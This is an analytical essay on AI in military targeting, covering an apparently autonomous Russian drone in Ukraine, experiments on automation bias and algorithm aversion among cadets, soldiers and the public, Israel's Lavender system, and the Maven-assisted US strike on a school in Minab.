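- **No antenna.** The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the drone was flying in a group of about six and that none of them was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering. As Rzeczpospolita notes, a missing antenna would not prove that the drone chose its own target, since it could have been following a preset route.
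- **The computer.** Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, which cost a few hundred dollars and can analyse images during flight. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs.
- **The stored images.** The module was not encrypted, and it contained pictures of the terrain. These would have helped the drone stay on course.
- **The code.** Ukrainian officials say it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the most direct evidence that the software could select targets.

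The code is also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check. The reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones that had failed to explode and photographed the modules inside. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claims about its software come from Ukrainian officials and experts, who know the weapons well but also have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Russia has not publicly confirmed any of this.

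The drone's training and similar attacks suggest that it was aiming for propane tanks, but it hit a wall on the way, so the point of impact does not show what it had selected, or whether it had selected anything yet. The deaths of the people beside the wall may have resulted from a navigation error rather than a bad choice of target. The two errors need different remedies, since better recognition of propane tanks would not stop a drone from flying into a building.

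Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that the Nvidia module was the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also cites her caution that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes the civilian deaths as the first of this kind that Ukraine has documented.

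*Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, that fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test two years earlier. Nobody appears to have verified the claim. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has also said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that choose their own targets. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests.

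Some experts argue that weapons should be required to have AI because a shell or an unguided bomb cannot detect what it will hit. A drone that searches for a particular object may well land closer to it than one flying to coordinates. But that accuracy protects civilians only if the people sending the drone choose lawful targets. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its test drones at military recruitment centres and at pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, though it isn't clear why. If an operator sends a drone to hit an ordinary petrol station, perfect recognition makes it more likely to hit a civilian object.

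A pilot with a working video link might have seen people running and turned the drone away, though someone prepared to aim at a petrol station might also have carried on. The drone had no antenna, so no one could make that choice during the flight.

### Why some Ukrainian developers leave the choice to a pilot

Ukrainian developers have a practical reason to limit autonomy. Ihor Matviyuk, the head of a drone company, estimates that camouflage hides most targets at the front from the software. Soldiers put vehicles under nets, in barns or among trees. Less strict software might recognise the corner of a tank showing through branches, but it would also mistake more sheds and tractors for targets. A pilot can notice tyre tracks that lead into a wood and end there, or remember that a bush beside the road wasn't there yesterday.

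If software would miss most of the targets at the front, little is lost by leaving the choice of target to the pilot and automating the rest. Meduza reports that machine vision has so far been used at scale only to lock on to a target after an operator has chosen it. Developers can automate more of an attack on another drone, because a drone against the sky is easier to spot than a tank under a net. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptors that can carry out much of the pursuit of a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, by themselves. The operator still selects the Shahed and orders the attack, according to Outlook India.

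## How people respond to a machine's advice

Leaving the choice of target to a person helps only if that person can tell the software's good suggestions from its bad ones. People fail at this in two ways. Automation bias leads them to trust the machine too much, as when an officer approves a strike on a school bus because the software labelled it a troop carrier. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's output although it is more reliable than the alternative, and it might lead an officer to ignore a correct warning that the vehicle is a bus.

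A single mistake rarely shows whether someone tends to trust a machine's advice too much, too little, or about the right amount. Someone who follows bad advice may have had good reason to trust it, so researchers have to compare how often people follow advice with how often it is right.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, such as a box drawn around a tractor and labelled "rocket launcher". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an analyst may look straight at a launcher under a net and move on because there is no box around it. Reviewing the software's proposals can catch errors of commission but not errors of omission, because a target the software missed produces no proposal to review.

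People can become less likely to catch a machine's errors as the machine becomes more accurate. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Reduced checking can cancel out an improvement in the software. If a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 proposals and its reviewer catches 40, ten get through. With a better program that makes only ten errors, the same number get through if the reviewer has stopped checking.

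Reviewers can miss a machine's errors through inattention, but also because deferring to an accurate machine is often sensible. If a reviewer who is right 90 per cent of the time and a program that is right 99 per cent of the time each choose between "hostile" and "civilian", and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in about 108 of 1,000 cases. The program will be right in 99 of those. A reviewer who always defers will make ten errors instead of 100, but will catch none of the program's mistakes. To do better, the reviewer needs a way to identify the other nine cases, in which the program is wrong, such as a second source.

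### West Point cadets and the aircraft test

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin report the most detailed experiment on soldiers in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, where Resnick Samotin works. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

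Participants had to identify an aircraft as belonging to their own country's forces or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, the picture showed enough to work out the answer, while in the five harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden.

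After giving a first answer, participants usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could then change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice would be right, so it was wrong about half the time. In about one round in nine, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

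| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's descriptive tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to its text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| The same, with a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| The same, with an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
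| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper does not explain why its text and tables give different switching rates. The tables leave out the rounds without advice, but including them would lower the rates only to about 12 and 20 per cent. The rates in the text are roughly half those in the tables, so they may count only some of the switches. The tables are the better basis for comparison with other studies because the 23 per cent figure matches the overall rate in the larger survey from which the public sample came. In both the text and the tables, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

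In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice and switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could make this error in them. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about one time in twelve and the public more than one time in six. These rates leave out cases in which someone had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI agreed. On a battlefield, such agreement could be dangerous because it looks like confirmation.

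Kahn and colleagues' measure can't support their further conclusion that algorithm aversion was equally common in both groups and far more common than automation bias. They counted 229 cases of aversion among the cadets, but the AI gave correct advice in only about 258 of the cadets' easier rounds. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of those rounds, but they got 77 per cent right in practice. Many of the 229 were probably rounds in which a cadet was right the first time and the AI agreed. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

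The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the public. The researchers see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Their response was reasonable given what they had been told, but in this experiment the supposedly well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other. Relying on test results protects people only if the tests resemble the conditions in which soldiers will use the system.

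### Was it the training?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this teaching caused the difference. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), goes further than the study does, because the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

Other explanations are possible. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to insist on their first answer. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common, and received a small amount of course credit. Seventy-two per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public sample.

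After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and a combined index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, the cadets still made fewer errors when the advice was wrong. But people with higher scores on the AI index did not make significantly fewer errors, which counts against the idea that learning about AI protected the cadets. Their general military training may have helped, or they may have paid more attention.

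The cadets also rated AI's accuracy lower than the public did. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by about seven percentage points, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 27 points. Yet the cadets were more excited about AI and more likely to see benefits in it, so people can doubt its accuracy without being hostile to it. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

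### Nine thousand people in nine countries

The public sample came from a larger experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). The experiment gave the same aircraft test to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States). When given advice, participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time.

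Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to trust it most. Beginners in many subjects become overconfident before they learn enough to see the difficulties, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. The results fitted this prediction. After adjusting for other differences, the chance that someone would switch after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most.

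The upper end of this curve is based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly. The curve also measures how often people switched, whether or not the advice was right. A fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experts caught more errors or that they ignored more good advice.

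Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with little background in AI improved their answer only about half the time when they changed it on AI advice. Those with the most background did so nearly 70 per cent of the time. This suggests that knowledge of AI can help people choose which advice to take, at least if they are unsure of themselves.

Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after receiving the AI's advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds. Both are sensible responses to weak evidence, but they mean a machine has the most influence when people are least able to check its advice.

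### Simulated decisions to kill

People deferred to the machine's advice far more often in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first tested 135 people in a university laboratory and the second 423 online. The researchers presented the task as a drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

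In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked the people there as enemies or as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random.

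| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, participants trusted a life-sized robot and a projected one about equally. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1 per cent of those with a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text. Participants were influenced more if they thought the robot was intelligent, and on average the online group rated it better at the task than themselves.

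These rates look much higher than those in the aircraft test at least partly because Holbrook and colleagues counted only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the aircraft test, the advice was random and so contradicted about half of the first answers. If nearly all the switches followed a contradiction, the public's 23 per cent switching rate means they gave way in about 46 per cent of disagreements. The same calculation gives about 28 per cent for the cadets. On that basis, the public behaved fairly similarly in the two tests.

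Participants in the drone task also had little choice but to trust the adviser, because they couldn't look at the symbol again and, on average, rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. Those who stood by their answer after a disagreement had started out much more confident than those who changed it. The researchers say that they did not intend the task to resemble real targeting. The results are good evidence that people who can't check for themselves will follow a confident adviser, even when the imagined stakes are high, but weaker evidence of how analysts who can replay a video would respond.

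Participants were less willing to change their minds if they had first identified the people as civilians than if they had identified them as enemies, so some reluctance to kill remained even in a simulation.

### Tests on serving soldiers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports almost the opposite result. The researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader's summary on the same page says that the experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts, and that more vengeful participants approved more strikes.

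This study is closer to actual targeting than the others because it has a large sample, military participants and a realistic interface. But preferring a human analyst's advice is a mistake only if the analyst is no more reliable than the software. If a strike could kill many civilians, a soldier may reasonably want someone to have considered things the software can't measure. Participants who know researchers are watching may also be more careful than they would be on duty.

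The Israeli and American results can both be right. People may rely on a machine when they have to identify something from poor evidence, and resist it when they would be responsible for killing civilians. The reluctance of Holbrook's participants is consistent with this. An army could then have both problems, with analysts who accept wrong labels and commanders who distrust correct recommendations based on accurate labels.

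Other studies of serving officers measure their attitudes rather than their behavior. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, asking them to judge hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions whose features varied at random. The officers' trust depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming up with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. These results suggest that soldiers are not naive about AI, but an officer who expresses doubts in a survey may still approve whatever a system recommends.

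*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) found that advisers still influenced cadets who had worked with them for months. Sixty-two American cadets spent three months in command simulations with either a robot or a human assistant that helped with tasks such as validating targets. They then faced an invented dilemma whose options ranged from sacrificing soldiers to save civilians, which would lead to six million deaths, to sacrificing civilians to save soldiers, which would lead to four million, with three compromises in between.

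Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after advice to minimise total deaths. The share was almost the same for those with a robot adviser (49 per cent) and those with a human one (48 per cent). The advisers then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 changed again. Sixteen returned to their original choice. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because someone asked them again.

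In the aircraft test, cadets also switched at similar rates for both sources, 6.5 per cent for AI advice and 6.1 per cent for human advice. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept a second opinion. Replacing the software with a human analyst would not remove that tendency, although a human analyst is less likely to repeat the same mistake many times.

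### Fatigue, stakes and orders

In these experiments, the participants' decisions could not kill anyone, and none of them had been awake for twenty hours. The cadets took about 12 minutes to complete the aircraft survey, whereas an analyst may review targets for a whole shift.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* examined tiredness by testing people who were looking for undersea threats, with and without software that marked possible targets. When they were alert, the software did not help them detect or classify threats. When they were tired, their detection with the software did not get worse and they did not rely on it more. However, they became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for a system in which an operator who has doubts is supposed to stop and ask someone else.

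The experiments also tested people one at a time. An officer in a headquarters may have to justify the delay to a superior after rejecting a proposal, but can point to the software after approving one. Kahn and colleagues note that a military could instruct soldiers, through its official procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Soldiers could then approve bad targets just by following their instructions, without any psychological bias. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had received roughly that kind of training.

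Higher stakes could make people more or less careful about accepting a machine's advice. Someone who might kill a family may look more carefully than a student doing an experiment for course credit, but someone who fears an incoming missile may accept the first label on the screen.

Military exercises could answer some of these questions. Military Times' *Air Force experiments with using AI to seek combat targets* (2025) describes a four-day simulated battle in which AI software developed under the Maven system gave targeting teams real-time recommendations. The Air Force wanted to speed up decisions and reduce the mental load on its staff. The organisers of an exercise like this could include deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many the teams caught while under pressure from their commanders.

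### Which remedies work?

Armed forces put most of their hope in training. No experiment has yet randomly assigned soldiers to take a course on AI or go untrained, then compared how often each group followed wrong advice. The West Point results are consistent with training being helpful, but they don't measure its effect. Horowitz and Kahn's curve even raises the possibility that a short introduction makes people trust AI more before they know enough to question it. A course would probably help more if soldiers had to practise catching a system's actual mistakes.

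Another proposal is to make people record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Participants did this in the aircraft test, the drone simulation and the study of robot advisers, and many changed their answers anyway. None of the three studies included a comparison group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear whether recording a first judgment reduced the machine's influence. The record does show where the person and the machine disagreed, and a commander could order a review of those cases.

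A person's first judgment may also become less independent of the machine over time. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three non-military experiments in which people sorted items with help from an AI that made systematic errors. People who had used the AI kept making the same errors after the researchers took it away, and in one experiment they did not improve with further practice. An analyst who has used a targeting program for months may have learned to misidentify the same vehicles that the program does, so someone who hasn't used it might provide a better check.

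Forced verification goes further by making the person do something before accepting the advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation first, or showing the AI's opinion only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. That is the best evidence for any of these remedies, though it doesn't come from targeting. Such a step takes time, and it helps only if the person has something to check the advice against, which Holbrook's participants lacked because they couldn't see the missing symbol again.

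Explanations are the only remedy that researchers have tested on a large group of soldiers with a realistic targeting system. In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations", according to the abstract. Reducing aversion helps if the recommendations are good, but explanations may also make people more willing to accept bad ones. Romeo and Conti warn that oversimplified or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation is more useful if it gives the officer something to check, such as the time and source of the image behind a label.

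## Human review when targets come in the thousands

The date and source of an image help an officer only if the officer has time to check them, and in a large air campaign there may be very little. Ten reviewers working 12-hour shifts have an average of 72 minutes per target if there are 100 targets a day, but only about seven minutes if there are 1,000. In seven minutes a reviewer can read the file but probably can't order a new satellite image and wait for it.

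Deadlines add to the pressure. If the whole list is due by evening, a reviewer who spends an hour on one doubtful building has less time for the others.

An army can get more review time by adding staff, but extra staff don't help if everyone relies on the same bad data. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and five reviewers must sign off on each target in turn. If they check against different sources and each catches half of the errors that reach them, fewer than one wrong target gets through on average. If all five rely on the same database entry for each target, and the entries for those 20 are wrong, all 20 may get through with five signatures each, however long the reviewers take.

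Reporting from Gaza mostly describes a shortage of time. The American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, seems to have involved both problems.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Israel has used at least three programs to produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel proposes buildings to strike, and Lavender proposes people. Where's Daddy tracks people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they enter their family homes. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its new system produced 100 in a day.

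The main public account of Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham anonymously that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Belonging to a chat group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. At its peak, the program marked about 37,000 people.

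According to Abraham's sources, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand about two weeks into the war. It found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time and approved its wide use. If the same error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said the program sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of fighters, people who shared a fighter's name, or people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter.

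One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man, and said a human reviewer added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Because the armed groups' fighters are men, checking the person's sex would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a policeman, a fighter's brother or a man who shared a fighter's name.

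Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which one person could do in 26 eight-hour shifts. Giving each name ten minutes would have taken about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 26 people with no days off. Reviewers who knew Arabic and had access to sensitive intelligence might have been hard to find, but finding 26 is not impossible for an army of Israel's size. The reviews also didn't all have to be done at once, since the army could not have bombed 37,000 people on the same day. The length of the list therefore doesn't fully explain why the reviews were so short.

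Where's Daddy created a different problem, which was delay. Abraham's sources said that hours could pass between the alert that a man was home and the bombing, and that sometimes he had left by then and the strike killed his family without him. The delay gave the army time to check again that he was at home, but if nobody did, the information became less reliable.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions.

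Some of this dispute is about wording, because a database that combines intelligence on people could also rank them. The denial and the officers' account may also both be accurate, since an army can have a rule requiring independent examination while its officers spend only 20 seconds on each one. The accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how every unit worked. Records of how long reviewers spent on each name and how many they rejected would help settle the matter, but Israel hasn't published any.

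### The number of civilian deaths a commander would accept

Later reporting focused more on what commanders allowed. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an Israeli order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, including those on thousands of lower-ranking fighters whom Israel had not made a priority in earlier wars. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said its forces had continued to act lawfully. Abraham had described similar limits of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior fighter and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

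Limits like these can matter more than the software's accuracy. Suppose a program marks 100 people, 90 of them fighters, and an army bombs all their homes. Each bomb kills the marked person and five civilians. The 90 correct strikes kill 450 civilians, and the ten mistaken strikes kill 60, counting the people wrongly marked. A reviewer who removed every mistaken name would prevent 60 of the 510 civilian deaths, or about 12 per cent. Lowering the limit, or striking the fighters somewhere other than at home, could prevent many more.

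Commanders also decide what score makes someone a target. Abraham's sources said the number of names kept changing because it depended on where the army set the threshold. If a commander asks for more targets and the staff lower the threshold, reviewers have more names to check and less time for each, and a larger share of the names are probably wrong.

People chose the score, the civilian limit and the length of the review. Without the programs, though, an army would have struggled to find enough names for such permissive rules to matter on this scale.

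### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, one every 86 seconds on average. The monitoring group Airwars found that far more sites were targeted in the first days than in any recent American or Israeli campaign, according to The Intercept (2026).

The 86-second interval between strikes doesn't show how long anyone had to review a target, because several people can review different targets at once and can start before the war does. The New Indian Express reports that American staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day for three days could spend 43 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. A commander who had to approve them all in person over the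 same hours would have just over two minutes for each. One American targeting officer thought 80 an hour was possible with Maven, and at that rate the commander could finish in 12.5 hours.

In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, much of that work took several minutes in Maven. Staff could have spent the hours saved checking the targets, but officials say the order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalising them.

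### How a school stayed on the target list

On the first morning of the war, American missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but hasn't published its findings, so the public knows of them only through officials who spoke anonymously. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in September. Officials directly involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg about a series of smaller errors and missed chances to catch them.

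The school stood on land that had been part of a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base as one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school also had a website with photographs of girls in pink and white, and an entry in a local business listing.

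The database that the American military uses to develop targets still listed the building as a Guard facility. An intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but wrote a remark about them in a digital tool that had no link to that database. Staff looked at the building several more times in the following years, and nobody corrected the entry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. It also cites a New York Times finding that the analyst told one other person.

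The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to enter changes by hand. Congress's auditors reported its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine revised in April 2026, after the strike, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. One wrong entry can therefore put a school on a target list and leave it off the no-strike list.

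Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, says in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* that staff there knew the no-strike list was out of date. When Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the centre, its work on updating the list stopped.

In late February, staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. Planners gave high priority to paralysing the Guard's navy before Iran could respond. Under American procedure, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review each target. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the building's military classification stayed high throughout. But their agreement is little evidence that the classification was correct if they all relied on the same entry.

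Some staff at Central Command also thought that Maven would warn them about stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why the staff thought this. A planner who believes the software has already checked for old data will find a screen with no warning reassuring, even if the software never checked. This is an error of omission, as described earlier.

Two other checks might have caught the error. One was a review by specialists in civilian harm, who map the area around a target, assess whether civilians are there and look for safer ways to strike it. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces had improved their targeting in recent years with such teams. By 2026, cuts had reduced Central Command's team to one person. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because the command chose not to involve it in planning.

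The other was target vetting, an optional step in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command vetted some targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is still unclear whether the command used this optional process.

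### The strike and its victims

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. The bombing of Tehran began at about 9.40 in the morning, and the school's staff started calling parents to ask them to collect their children. One father came for his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on the way. He left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds, though the Associated Press could not verify the number.

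Iran shut down the internet that day and kept out most foreign journalists, and families feared punishment for speaking. No official list of the dead is public. The table shows how far the published figures differ. The Associated Press reports Airwars' count, Straight Arrow News reports Amnesty International's, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports the United Nations figure.

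| Who made the count | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars | 157 identified, and at most 168 | 123 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | Not given by EconoTimes |
| Bloomberg, June 2026 | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Iranian state media, as the Associated Press reports it | 168 | Not given separately |
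| Iranian state media, as Straight Arrow News reports it | At least 182 | At least 168, plus 14 teachers |
| Iranian Red Crescent, as Reuters reports it | 175 | Not given separately |

The Airwars count is the most reliable because its researchers spent months identifying every person. All the children they identified were 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. The figure of 168 children in some reports may actually be the total number of dead.

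President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. However, fragments from the site came from a Tomahawk, a missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Admiral Cooper later told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months when officials said in October that they planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress have drafted provisions to force its release, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The report does not appear to have been published since.

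In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The mission said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target in Minab, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times describes the mission's report as non-binding, though courts could eventually use it. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN body that received the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

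### Software, commanders and blame

Palantir says that neither the data nor the job of spotting faulty intelligence is its responsibility, and that nothing shows its software to have failed. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise.

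Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its own intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it. Another former Pentagon official blamed the cuts to civilian protection and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. General David Petraeus, who once led Central Command, said he believed a person made the final decision. That is probably right, but it doesn't establish how much the person knew.

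CNN puts more of the blame on senior commanders. It says the targeting databases contained warnings that some records on Iran were old and needed review. Three sources told CNN that commanders approved some strikes based on those records anyway, and two of the sources said the reason was "expediency". The text carried by KEYT, a local American broadcaster, says the strike on the school was one of these strikes. American officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

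This account is rather different from Bloomberg's, in which staff were confident in the record and expected Maven to flag it if it was out of date. Each account could be true of different people. The database entry may have carried a warning that reached a senior commander, while a planner working from Maven's map saw only a Guard facility. Or so many entries may have carried the warning that people stopped paying attention to it. The Pentagon's report, if published, might show which of these happened.

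The initial accounts are another reason for caution. In March, one person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that the building had been on the target list as a factory (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A second said an arms depot in the same area was a target, but didn't know whether the school was hit by mistake or had been confused with the depot. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore) described preliminary findings that pointed to old information about the neighbouring base. Later reports agree about the old information, but their sources may also want to protect their own part of the system.

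People had classified the school as a naval base years earlier, and none of these accounts shows that an AI model misidentified it from an image. If the officials are right, Maven quickly moved the old classification into a list of recommended targets, where staff who trusted the software too much did not question it. Blaming people for this is fair, but the software's design still matters. For instance, a map that displayed "last confirmed in 2015" beside each building would have made the mistake easier to notice.

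### Would a longer pause have helped?

An extra hour would almost certainly have changed nothing if the commander could see only the building's classification and coordinates. In the earlier model, this would be a pause without new evidence. The classification was wrong, everyone was confident in it, and nothing on the screen would have contradicted it.

Even an old image would have been more useful than the label. Targeting staff reportedly used seven-year-old imagery, from about 2019. The painted walls and play markings were visible from space by 2018, and an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. A reviewer who had studied that imagery for ten minutes, instead of reading the label, might have recognized the school. But others looked at the building in later years and left the entry unchanged, so more time would have improved the chances of discovery but not guaranteed it.

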